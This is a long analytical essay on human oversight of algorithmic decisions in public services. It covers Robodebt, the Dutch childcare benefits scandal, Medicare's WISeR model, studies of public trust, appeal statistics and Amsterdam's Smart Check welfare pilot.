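Outcomes alone work best for judging decisions when everyone agrees what the decisions are for. The judges in Angelova and colleagues' study may legally consider only the risk of misconduct, so misconduct is a reasonable measure of their skill. Virginia's judges may also consider blame, and reoffending rates don't measure whether they weighed it correctly.

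Protection also makes it hard to tell whether risk scores are right, both in VioGén and in child welfare. If police guard a woman after a high score and nobody attacks her, the score may have been wrong or the protection may have worked. Blind checks by experienced officers would help, though experts can share the same mistaken idea of what danger looks like.

Randomly withholding a tool's output can show what difference it makes. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020) reports, as far as the researchers know, the first real-world randomised trial of risk scores given to judges. A judge deciding on release before trial received the scores and a recommendation only in randomly chosen cases. This design measures the effect of showing the output, but doesn't by itself identify which overrides were right. Deliberately showing officials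 false scores would test their vigilance more directly, but De-Arteaga and colleagues consider that unethical in child protection. An agency could instead test officials on closed cases with known answers.

All of this assumes that the reviewer has the power to give the right answer. In two of the best-known failures of automated government, much of the harm came from rules that the people handling individual cases could not change.

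### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran in various forms from 2015, used simple arithmetic instead of machine learning. The welfare agency compared the income people had reported while claiming benefits with their annual income in tax records, and asked them to explain any mismatch. If they did not reply or could not supply the details, the agency often spread their annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt from the average.

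But the law based most of these benefits on what a person earned each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income while claiming benefits. Her annual income is A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation makes it look as though she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight she reported nothing. Like the restaurant worker in the invented benefits office, she faces a demand because her income was irregular.

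Before Robodebt, officials investigated mismatches themselves and could ask employers for payroll records. Robodebt moved much of that work to recipients, who sometimes had to find payslips from years earlier. Recipients were therefore best placed to correct an error, but they could do so only if they understood the letter and still had the evidence. Officials could enter the payslips and reduce a recipient's debt, but they couldn't decide that the agency should stop averaging income.

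The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, traced the fault to the policy's design and to the senior officials and ministers responsible for it. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law, but the proposal went ahead without the necessary change in legislation. Frontline staff later raised concerns with managers, who had the authority to act but kept the scheme running.

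Decisions in individual cases didn't stop the averaging either. Some members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals found that it could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal those rulings or apply their reasoning to everyone else. It conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case about a debt claimed from Deanna Amato.

An extra reviewer at the end of the Robodebt process could have caught typing errors and mismatched names. But if her instructions told her to accept averaged income, she would have routinely approved unlawful debts, and her override rate would have been low because she was following the policy. Green's proposal that an agency justify a system before adopting it is meant to prevent this kind of failure, but it would have helped only if the people approving Robodebt had seen the legal advice.

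### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Officials played a larger part in the Dutch scandal. The tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance and tried to recover money it believed they had wrongly claimed. Software scored applications for risk, and officials examined those with high scores. Separate anti-fraud teams investigated childcare agencies and stopped payments to parents who used them. Some families therefore came under suspicion because of a software score, and others because officials had decided to act against everyone using a particular agency.

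The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found in 2020 that the tax authority had processed data on applicants' nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, including in the risk model. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials who received high-scoring applications did not learn the reason for the score. An official could examine a file carefully and still not discover that nationality had contributed to its selection for review. She would also not see similar applications that had escaped review because the applicants were Dutch.

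If an official found that a parent could not prove she had paid her full share of the childcare costs, the tax authority could demand back the whole year's allowance. A parent who had received €10,000 and failed to document a payment of €200 might therefore owe €10,000. Applying the rule could ruin her family even when the official was right about the €200.

The parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020. It criticised the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts. Parliament had passed a strict law, and the tax authority and the courts had interpreted it in a way that left little room to consider hardship. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, did not change its interpretation until October 2019.

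In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote a memo advising that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Managers did not follow her advice, and it did not reach anyone who would. She had read the relevant cases and had the expertise to recognise the injustice, but she lacked the authority to change the outcome.

Removing nationality from the model would have made selection fairer, but parents selected for other reasons would still have faced the all-or-nothing rule. Giving officials more information about the score would not have changed that rule either. Officials would have needed the power to reduce a demand in proportion to the mistake, which eventually required the courts to change how they read the law.

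### WISeR and reviewers' incentives

A recent American programme adds a commercial incentive to the reviewer's position. Medicare is the federal health insurance scheme for older people and some disabled people. In June 2025, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services announced its WISeR model, to start in six states in January 2026. Under the model, technology companies help decide whether Medicare should cover certain treatments. The companies use AI to help screen requests, but only a licensed clinician can decide that a treatment does not qualify.

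On paper, this is a strong human-in-the-loop design because a person with relevant training must decide each refusal. But the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for their performance on other measures, so a clinician who rejects an AI recommendation to refuse treatment may reduce her employer's income.

A low override rate would be especially hard to interpret here, because the AI might be accurate or clinicians might be reluctant to approve what it recommends refusing. An independent clinician could assess a random sample of requests without seeing the AI's output or the company's decision. The sample should include approved requests, to check whether the companies also approve unnecessary treatment. If the independent clinician often approved requests that the company had refused, Medicare would have a reason to examine how it pays the companies as well as how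 their clinicians use the software.

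## Whether human review makes people trust government AI

Agencies also promise human review because they expect it to reassure the public. Researchers have tested this with surveys, interviews and experiments, mostly by describing a service to people and asking what they think of it. In these studies, "trust" can mean that people trust the agency, accept the tool, or believe the agency treated them fairly.

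A person can have one of these attitudes without the others. The restaurant worker in the invented benefits office example might trust the office because it has always paid her on time, and accept that it needs software to check thousands of claims for errors. She could still think it treated her unfairly by cutting her rent support without asking about her shifts. People can even accept a technology they don't trust. In an American survey experiment by Sarah Kreps and colleagues, described in PsyPost's *The trust paradox of AI*, people supported AI technologies despite doubting that they were trustworthy, partly because they expected later versions to be better.

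### Choosing between permit systems

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options whose features vary at random, which lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choice. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, ran one with 2,143 UK residents in December 2019. Participants compared five pairs of systems for deciding work visas and five for residents' parking permits. For parking, some read that officials had limited discretion under a location-based policy, while others read that officials had a lot of discretion because the permits depended on need and caring responsibilities.

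The description of human involvement said an administrator processed the application "with 75% of the decision made by the computer algorithm", or with 100%, 50% or 25%. The table shows how many percentage points some of the features added to the chance that people chose a system.

| Feature | Visas | Parking, limited discretion | Parking, large discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official makes 75% of the decision, not 0% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
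| Algorithm is 99% accurate, not 80% | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| Applicants can appeal | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Information about the algorithm is available | 3 | 5 | 3 |

People cared much more about accuracy and appeals than about how much of the decision an official made. Only the visa figure in the first row is statistically significant by the usual standard. The 3-point figure for parking meets only a looser standard, and the 1-point figure could easily be due to chance. When officials had a lot of discretion, participants most liked systems in which the official made 25% of the decision, but that result also meets only the looser standard.

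Participants also rated each system's fairness. Officials' involvement had a detectable effect on these ratings only for visas, again by the looser test, and the right to appeal had about three times as much effect. The University of Exeter announced the study under the headline *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*, which describes one of the study's weaker effects. Horvath's comment in the announcement, that people want technology that works and will then "forgo heavy human supervision", fits the results better.

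The researchers had expected human involvement to make people more tolerant of an inaccurate algorithm. If participants had seen the official as someone who catches errors, the algorithm's accuracy should have mattered less when the official made more of the decision, but it mattered about as much. This counts against the strongest version of Green's claim that review makes faulty systems look acceptable. Participants who knew that an algorithm was wrong one time in five still disliked it, though applicants for real permits rarely know the error rate.

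The experiment has other limits. Participants had to choose between two systems that both used AI, so their choices show which they preferred, not whether they would accept either. They never saw a system with no person in it, because an administrator processed the application even when the algorithm made 100% of the decision. Human involvement had its clearest effect on visas, which few participants would ever need, so that result shows how they wanted the government to treat other people.

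### Assurances of human involvement

Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo ran an online experiment on how people respond to the promise that humans will stay involved in decisions, reported in *The importance of the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop"* (2021). According to a summary in *Exploring citizens’ stances on AI in public services* (Schmager, Grøder and colleagues, 2024), telling people about the AI system and the part humans play in decisions improved their attitudes to AI, and people with concerns weren't ready for AI to make decisions about them on its own. The improvement was statistically significant, meaning it was unlikely to be due to chance, but the summary doesn't give its size, so an agency can't tell from it how much such a promise would improve attitudes.

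*Algorithmic governance* (2025), a more recent experiment, had similar results. It surveyed 842 senior Finnish officials and a representative sample of 3,245 citizens about automated decisions in child protection. Both groups saw the decisions as more legitimate when a human had discretion and when the algorithm was transparent. The effects were larger among the officials, so officials who judge by their own reactions may overestimate how much a promise of review reassures the public.

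### Interviews about a Norwegian welfare service

Schmager and colleagues' own study helps explain why people want a human involved. In 2022 they showed 20 people in Norway a prototype welfare website that asked for permission to use their data to predict how long they would be on sick leave. A caseworker would use the prediction as extra information, and the person might avoid an unnecessary meeting. A chart of the process on the website showed the caseworker's role.

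Nineteen of the 20 participants agreed to the tool's use. About 40% gave a higher comfort rating after using the prototype than before, and 20% gave a lower one. But the first question was about AI in public services and the second was about "such a tool", so the changes may reflect the different questions. Nobody saw a version without the caseworker, so the ratings don't measure how much difference she made.

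Several participants said they felt reassured that a person would be involved. One worried about having nobody to complain to if a machine decided, and another said that you can explain to a person what is wrong. They wanted someone they could talk to. Human review doesn't always provide that, because a caseworker can approve a flag without contacting the claimant.

Two participants preferred to leave humans out. One thought that pushy people get more from officials than people with real problems who ask for little. A similar worry could explain why Horvath and colleagues' participants seemed to want a smaller role for officials when parking permits depended on need, but that experiment didn't record their reasons.

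Trust in the agency was a separate influence. One person said, "I don't have time to read all this, but I trust the government." That person's consent had little to do with the chart or the caseworker. Norwegians have unusually high trust in their government, so people in other countries might respond less favorably to the same website.

### British research on consultation tools

In July and August 2023, before the Department for Transport had built CAT, a consultancy ran three-hour workshops for the department with 71 members of the public in London, Newport and Glasgow. It also interviewed ten people who had recently written to a public body or answered a consultation, and nine representatives of transport organisations. The department's *Using AI in consultations and correspondence* (2023) reports that participants were more comfortable with AI sorting consultation responses than with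 AI drafting replies to letters, a task they thought needed empathy.

After hearing about the department's planned safeguards, most participants were comfortable with AI analysing consultations. For AI-drafted letters, some still wanted reassurance that officials would check the text properly. Of several possible notices to the public, participants supported the most open one, which said that AI had helped to draft the reply and that "It has been fully checked by a human." To use that wording honestly, the department would need evidence that its review is thorough.

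In April 2026, Think Digital Partners' *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* reported the department's position that people review all AI outputs, as its research found the public expects. This seems to conflict with the department's evaluation of CAT, which made checks on individual theme assignments optional. Also, the notice that participants liked was about letters, and the workshops were too small to show what the whole public expects.

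In May and June 2025, Nesta, a British research and innovation foundation, asked 144 people in 18 small groups about Consult. They watched videos, discussed the tool's benefits and risks, and answered questions over about three and a half hours. Nesta then summarised their views in a public "advisory label" for the tool. According to Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?*, 60% felt positive about the use of Consult and 18% felt negative, while 42% said they were comfortable with the risks and 34% said they weren't.

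Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025) also measured trust in the public sector. The share of participants who trusted public bodies to use AI responsibly rose from 34% to 45% during the sessions. So at least 15% of participants, or about 22 people, felt positive about Consult without saying they trusted public bodies with AI. The rise can't be credited to human oversight, because there was no comparison group and participants also learned about the tool, heard other people's views and were themselves consulted.

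Nesta reports that 85% of participants thought human oversight was "a necessary safeguard". Participants were actually asked to choose up to three of six measures that mattered most, which is a milder question than whether oversight is necessary. Still, 85% is strong support, since each measure would have received about 50% if everyone had picked three at random. In Nesta's example of oversight, an analyst assigned themes to a sample of responses and compared them with the tool's. This would be a blind check if the analyst hadn't seen the tool's answers first. Participants wanted larger samples for more important decisions, and some wanted experienced overseers.

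Nesta says Consult will need a new assessment after significant changes, such as removing the step in which people verify and approve themes. Nesta's examples don't include reviewers who keep approving themes but stop checking them carefully. The label could therefore remain valid while the oversight that reassured people got worse.

### Whether the promise works without good review

These studies differ in what they told participants about human review.

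| Study | Main attitude measured | What participants learned about the review |
|---|---|---|
| Horvath and colleagues | Preference between tools; fairness | The official's share of the decision and the algorithm's accuracy |
| Aoki | Attitude to AI | That humans were involved |
| *Algorithmic governance* | Legitimacy | Whether a human had discretion |
| Schmager and colleagues | Comfort with the tool; trust in government | The caseworker's place in the process |
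| Department for Transport | Comfort with two uses | The department's planned safeguards |
| Nesta | Acceptance of the tool; trust in public bodies | How people would oversee the tool |

None of these descriptions includes the share of errors that reviewers catch. Horvath and colleagues came closest, but gave only the algorithm's accuracy. Participants could therefore respond only to the promise of review and their assumptions about its quality. An agency with careless reviewers could give the same description and would presumably get the same response.

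This supports a limited version of the claim that a promise of review reassures people whether or not the review works. The promise can reassure people somewhat when they don't know how good the review is, though the effect was small in Horvath and colleagues' experiment. The studies don't show that people would stay reassured if they learned the review was poor. Participants in the Department for Transport's workshops had doubts about checking, and those in Nesta's were interested in sample sizes and experience, which suggests that some people would not stay reassured.

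An experiment could test this directly by describing the benefits office's model to four groups and changing only what it tells them about the caseworkers:

1. The first group learns that no caseworker reviews the model's flags.
2. The second learns that caseworkers review every flag, but not how well.
3. The third learns that they catch nine wrong flags in ten.
4. The fourth learns that they catch one wrong flag in ten.

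If the third and fourth groups were equally reassured, the promise would matter more to people than the quality of the review. If the second group responded like the third, people would be assuming review is good unless told otherwise. The researchers should ask separately about trust in the office, acceptance of the model and fairness to the claimant, since the answers may differ.

### When trust is warranted

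Horvath and colleagues point out that people who lack confidence in a procedure may not use the service or abide by its decisions. A claimant who distrusts the benefits office might not apply for support she is owed, or might hesitate to send payslips that would clear up a mistake. If the office's human review is good, telling claimants about it could help them.

Trust is warranted when people have good evidence that the system and its reviewers do what the agency promises. In *Human Trust in AI*, a review of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) similarly says that AI's value in economic decisions depends on whether people rely on it appropriately. An agency that measures only how much people trust it cannot tell whether that trust is warranted.

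Suppose two benefits offices each use a model that flags 1,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly. Caseworkers at both offices keep every correct flag, but those at one office catch more of the wrong ones.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags cleared | 180 | 20 |
| Flags confirmed | 820 | 980 |
| Confirmed flags that are wrong | 20 (2.4%) | 180 (18.4%) |

Both offices can truthfully write "a caseworker has checked this decision" in their letters. Someone who receives a letter from Office A has good reason to believe her claim contained an error, though she may still be one of the 20. At Office B, nearly one letter in five is wrong, and the same sentence might persuade some of the people who receive a wrong letter not to object. Green's worry about false reassurance applies to Office B. Office A's assurance is better founded, unless the rule its caseworkers apply is unlawful or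 unjust, as it was in Robodebt.

To earn warranted trust, an office could publish how many deliberately planted errors its caseworkers catch and the results of blind checks on a random sample. The Department for Transport says it published its evaluation of CAT partly to foster public trust. People can judge more from the evaluation than from a promise, but it did not measure how many of CAT's errors officials catch.

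Publishing such figures could reduce trust in Office B, which would be appropriate until its review improved. Participants in these studies did not judge figures like these, but those in Horvath and colleagues' study responded more strongly to the algorithm's accuracy than to how much of the decision an official made. They might well also care about the reviewers' accuracy if an agency disclosed it.

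## What affected people can see, contest and change

The right to appeal mattered a lot to people in Horvath and colleagues' experiment, but using it takes several steps, and a person can fail at any of them. In the invented benefits office, the restaurant worker would have to find out that a model had flagged her, get an explanation she could use, and reach someone who could restore her rent support. For her appeal to help others like her, the office would also have to correct the model.

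### Finding out that AI was used

The office's letter may mention only that two income records don't match, which a caseworker could have noticed without a model. The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about solely automated decisions that significantly affect them, but the office could argue that this duty doesn't apply because its caseworkers review the decision. Article 26 of the EU AI Act goes further by requiring organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system from the Act's list of sensitive uses to make, or help make, decisions about them. EU lawmakers have postponed this duty, along with the others for benefits systems, until December 2027.

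Some governments also publish registers of the algorithms they use. Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes Smart Check, software the city tested in 2023 to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Most applicants would learn far more from this entry than from a letter. It lists the kinds of data the model used, such as housing, income, assets and earlier benefits, and explains that one employee would check each flagged application, another would investigate and a third would decide.

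But the entry is outdated and incomplete. As of its last update, in September 2025, it listed Smart Check as "out of use" but still included the city's claims from before the pilot, such as that the model was better than staff at picking applications to investigate. It doesn't mention the pilot's disappointing results, or that a council representing welfare recipients had asked the city to stop. A register also describes systems rather than individual cases, so an applicant could not learn from it whether Smart Check had flagged her.

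People often learn more from journalists. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) describes how officials accidentally sent key information to reporters investigating Rotterdam's welfare fraud algorithm. Amsterdam was more open. After a public records request, it released several versions of its Smart Check model and data on how the model had assessed real applicants. In an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reporters used this material to see how the model would score an invented applicant (Pulitzer Center, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*, 2025), a test that few real applicants could run for themselves.

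### Getting a usable explanation

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment.

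The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because a person could not readily understand them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

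The Dutch data protection regulator proposed more detailed standards in April 2026. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the regulator wants organisations to give everyone a general explanation, usually before the decision, and a personal one on request. The personal explanation should cover the data used, the weight of each factor, any intermediate scores, and how the data led to the decision. The regulator suggests starting with the main points and the person's rights, then offering more detail to those who want it. It cites an Amsterdam court's ruling that words such as "may" and "possibly" are unclear. It also says an organisation that limits an explanation must tell the person and give the reason.

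By these standards, the benefits office might tell the restaurant worker in a letter that her claim scored 0.9, that the office checks every claim above 0.8, and that her score was high mainly because her declared income differed from her employer's report in five of the last six months. She would then know to send her payslips. A letter saying that "various factors may have contributed" would not tell her what to respond to.

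The draft covers only fully automated decisions, so Article 86 of the AI Act would help more if a caseworker reviews each flag. When an organisation bases a significant, harmful decision on a high-risk AI system's output, Article 86 gives the person affected a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if an official signed it. The right depends on the Act's classification of high-risk systems, so claimants probably can't rely on it before December 2027. It also doesn't entitle them to a new decision.

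In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) argue that most work on explaining AI is too technical for the public, covers only the model's internal workings, and is not connected to anything people can do. They borrow a distinction between nominal transparency, in which an organisation releases information, and effective transparency, in which people can understand and use it. The letter about five mismatched months provides effective transparency only if someone at the office reads the payslips its recipient sends back.

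### Reaching someone who can change the decision

When an organisation relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision, Article 22(3) of the GDPR entitles the affected person to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the automation, as is common in government, that law must itself provide suitable safeguards. The organisation that made the decision also provides the human intervention, so the reviewer may be a colleague of the person who set the decision threshold.

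The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law. It defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" and lets organisations make more such decisions than before, but they must tell people about the decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The conditions are tighter when organisations use sensitive data such as health records, so a disabled claimant has somewhat stronger protection than the restaurant worker, whose file might contain only her income and rent.

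Once an official has meaningfully reviewed the decision, the claimant must use the ordinary route instead, which in most countries means objecting to the agency and then appealing to a court or tribunal. This may suit her better, because a tribunal is independent and can overrule the agency.

Many people harmed by a flag never get a decision they can appeal. According to the Pulitzer Center investigation, an Amsterdam official's figures showed that more than half of the city's investigations of welfare applications found no wrongdoing. Investigators can ask for bank records, summon people to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, and their payments may be delayed in the meantime. Someone who gets her benefit after six weeks of this could complain about the delay, but there is no refusal for a tribunal to overturn.

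### What appeal figures leave out

Neither the GDPR nor the UK Act requires agencies to publish how many people ask for human intervention or how often it changes the result. Better figures exist for Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many Americans receive their public health insurance. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that in 2023 these insurers wholly or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. The figures don't show how many of the refusals involved AI.

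It is tempting to conclude that about four refusals in five were wrong. But the overall error rate depends mostly on people who never appealed:

Overall error rate = a × s + (1 − a) × u

Here a is the share of refusals that people appealed, s is the share of appeals that succeeded, and u is the error rate among refusals that were not appealed. With a at 0.117 and s at 0.817, the first term is about 0.096. The appeal figures alone are consistent with an overall error rate anywhere from 9.6%, if every unappealed refusal was right, to 97.9%, if every one was wrong.

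People may appeal mainly when they have a strong case, which would make u lower than s. But people with strong cases may also give up because they are ill, have lost their papers, can't read the letter or fear that complaining will bring more trouble. A successful appeal doesn't always reveal an error, because the person may have supplied evidence that the first decision-maker couldn't have had.

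An agency can estimate u by re-examining a random sample of the decisions nobody appealed. Suppose the benefits office cuts 1,000 payments, 100 people appeal and 80 win. The office draws 200 of the other 900 cases at random and finds that 60 of those cuts were wrong. It can then estimate the total:

80 + 900 × (60 / 200) = 350 wrong cuts

Allowing for chance, the true error rate is probably between 30% and 40%. The sample also identifies 60 people the office owes money, though the office would have to check the remaining 700 cases to find everyone it owes.

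In Michigan, a wider review revealed a rate of error that the state could not have found by counting appeals. According to the Pulitzer Center investigation, the state falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. When it re-examined about 22,000 fraud findings that its software had made without human involvement, it reversed 93% of them.

Winning also doesn't undo all the harm. If the restaurant worker wins after four months, the office can pay her what it owes, but she may already have borrowed money or lost her home. The GDPR lets people claim compensation for harm from a breach of data protection law, but she would have to show a breach, and a wrong score might not be one.

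### Whether a successful appeal reaches the model

Amsterdam trained Smart Check on about 3,400 earlier investigations so that the model could learn which features of an application were associated with problems. If an investigator had mistakenly recorded a problem in one of those files and the applicant later won an objection, the model would keep learning from the mistake unless someone corrected the label in the training data. The city's register entry doesn't describe a process for making such corrections.

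The law does little to require agencies to retrain models that learned from incorrect data. The GDPR lets people correct inaccurate data about themselves, but it is much less clear that an agency must then retrain its model. Article 15 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use to limit the risk that biased outputs will influence later ones. This requirement doesn't cover a model that an agency trains once and leaves unchanged, even if some of its original labels were wrong.

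Sending the results of appeals back to the developers would help, but one corrected label among 3,400 would barely change a model. These labels would also come disproportionately from people who know how to appeal. If the benefits office trained its model only on these labels, the model might become more accurate for claimants with an adviser but not for everyone else.

The office would do better to treat the restaurant worker's successful appeal as a reason to look for similar cases. It could find every claim flagged for irregular income, have caseworkers check them, and change the labelling instructions if the same mistake keeps appearing. Otherwise it could repeat what happened under Robodebt, when people won individual cases while the government went on averaging everyone else's income.

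### Involving people before a system exists

Appeals come after the harm has begun, so some researchers want affected people to help decide whether and how an agency uses AI. In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) propose this for American public benefits, drawing on a workshop with recipients, advocates, officials and technical experts. They say the most effective way to limit harm is to ask first whether an algorithm suits the task, and not use one if it doesn't.

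If an agency does use one, they want people involved in individual decisions and current recipients involved in its adoption, design, use and oversight. Like the EDPS, they want overseers to have authority, training and time, and they add that oversight should be a dedicated job. Agencies should also schedule regular consultations with people outside the agency, including well after launch.

These proposals address several of the failures in earlier cases, but nobody has tested them together. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that research doesn't yet show which forms of oversight suit benefits programs, or what training reviewers need. But they also write that human oversight improves outcomes and limits bias. They cite Green's 2022 paper for this, although Green concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight that policies expect of them.

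There is also limited evidence that public participation leads to responsible AI, according to Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025) in *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, who warn of "pseudo-participation". Their paper is a workshop proposal and reports no findings of its own. Mariani, Sacco and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered AI for Democracy*, similarly find little empirical research on how participation shapes AI systems.

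Lists of successful projects need careful reading because they can describe the same project's results differently. *The Right to AI* (2025) says that a project in which patients and clinicians helped to design medical AI "reduced diagnostic bias", while *The urban right to AI* (2026) says that the same project "identified bias risks" and mentions limited resources. Finding a risk of bias is useful, but it is a much smaller achievement than reducing bias.

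Recording what officials changed because of the advice they received is a better measure of consultation than counting workshops or participants, because an agency can consult many people and change nothing. Saxena and colleagues illustrate this measure with Boston's smart city programme, and it can be applied to Amsterdam's Smart Check in unusual detail.

### What Amsterdam's welfare recipients changed

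Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants while finding more applications with serious errors, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year. The model used 15 characteristics and a technique that makes each characteristic's contribution to a score fairly easy to see. The city consulted its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved the project.

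In autumn 2021, officials presented their plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, after three meetings, the council advised the city to stop. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, summarises the council's objections, and the Pulitzer Center investigation describes what officials did next.

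| The council's objection | The city's response |
|---|---|
| Using variables such as year of birth as signs of risk is discriminatory | Developers removed age and other variables |
| Only about 3% of applications are fraudulent, so processing everyone's data is disproportionate | Developers took more care to show responsible use of data, but continued |
| The city uses algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control | The city listed Smart Check in the register, but told elected councillors only in the month set for the pilot to begin |
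| The experiment should stop | The city ran the pilot in 2023 |

The objection about fraud rests partly on arithmetic, and the council was right that false accusations are hard to avoid when a problem is rare. If 30 of 1,000 applicants commit fraud, and a hypothetical model flags 80% of them and 10% of everyone else, it will flag 24 people who committed fraud and 97 who didn't, so four out of five flags will be wrong. Smart Check's own results could be better than this because it also looked for major errors, which are more common than fraud.

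The model was still unfair after age was removed. When the city tested it in May 2022, it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Developers then changed how much each group's past cases counted in training, and the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants disappeared in tests. In the live pilot of nearly 1,600 applications, bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

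Accounts of the pilot's accuracy differ. According to the Pulitzer Center investigation, Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that needed scrutiny. openresearch.amsterdam reports that Smart Check seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. According to both, the project ended because the city couldn't be sure that the model didn't discriminate. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped it in November 2023.

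openresearch.amsterdam concludes that citizen participation played a crucial role, and notes that elected councillors later shared the Participation Council's concerns. That seems generous. The council got some variables removed, which is a real change. But the city rejected its main advice and stopped 20 months later because of the pilot's results, shortly after Hans de Zwart, a researcher advising the project, had also recommended ending it.

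Stopping didn't give applicants a fair system either, because the city went back to relying on caseworkers, who according to its own analysis had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, told reporters that the council had always said the existing process was discriminatory. If officials had followed the council's advice in March 2022, they might never have measured that bias. Officials have promised a report on the bias but repeatedly delayed it.

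### Pamuk's case against relying on explanations

In *Beyond Transparency*, Zeynep Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, doubts that better explanations would give people like these applicants much control. She first considers counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what would have to be different for them to get another result. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice thought this kind of explanation might be enough.

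Pamuk accepts that a correct counterfactual helps people get what they want, but worries that it also gives the state more power over them. A decision usually has many possible counterfactuals, and the agency or its software chooses which to reveal. In her example, a child welfare system tells parents to move house or get mental health treatment if they want their child back. They can't tell whether the advice makes sense, but the stakes are so high that they have little choice except to follow it.

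Such explanations also suggest that the person is the problem. The benefits office could truthfully tell the restaurant worker that her claim would have passed if she had worked regular hours. She might then look for another job, even though the office should have stopped treating irregular hours as a sign of error.

Publishing technical details leaves most people dependent on experts to interpret them. Many explanations of complex models come from a simpler model that imitates the original, and someone has to judge which features to reproduce closely and which to approximate. Officials often need experts too, and Pamuk points out that they tend to hire the companies that build these tools, which have their own interests. Her example is Allegheny County, which has been remarkably open about its child welfare tool. Academics have used the data to reach conflicting conclusions about racial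 bias, but the county has never publicly defended its choices to the families most affected.

As an alternative, Pamuk proposes "system-level justification". The officials who chose a system would have to explain to the public what it is for, what it optimises, how it trades one kind of error against another, and which groups gain and lose. Citizens would then use public hearings, elected bodies, the press or protest to judge those choices by political standards they set themselves. She is concerned with whether a system is acceptable, which people can dispute even if it is legal.

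The benefits office would have to say why it set the threshold at 0.8, how many people with correct claims it expects to flag for each overpayment it finds, and why it is looking for overpayments at all. De Zwart similarly asked why Amsterdam didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

Pamuk's best example is the formula the UK government used to award school-leaving grades in 2020, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. Nearly 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. The government explained that it had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep results in line with earlier years, so people could trace the unfairness to officials' choices. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant left their posts.

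Those students all received their grades at about the same time and could easily compare them. Benefit claimants get separate letters and may be too ashamed to mention them, so a public justification might attract much less attention. Pamuk acknowledges that her proposal depends on an engaged public and on institutions that can impose consequences.

It also doesn't remove the need for experts. If officials say that the burden of wrong flags falls equally on all groups, someone has to check the calculation. In Amsterdam, journalists did this and found a bias that the city's documents hadn't mentioned. Applicants depended on those journalists, but that was better than depending only on the city or its consultants. The restaurant worker would also still need an explanation of her own case, because a public debate about the threshold wouldn't help her pay her rent.

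### The limits of participation

Giving affected people a greater say takes money and time. Members of an advisory council need clear explanations of technical choices, and often payment for their work. Still, three meetings with such a council cost little compared with the roughly €535,000 that Amsterdam estimates it spent on Smart Check. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, said she and a colleague had discussed whether the city could have spent that money on staff to contact residents in person.

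Deciding who should speak for everyone else is harder. Amsterdam had about 35,000 welfare recipients at the end of 2024, and no group of 15 could represent all their views. Members of the Participation Council were consulted for their experience of the benefits system, but Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought they felt too strongly about that system to ever support Smart Check.

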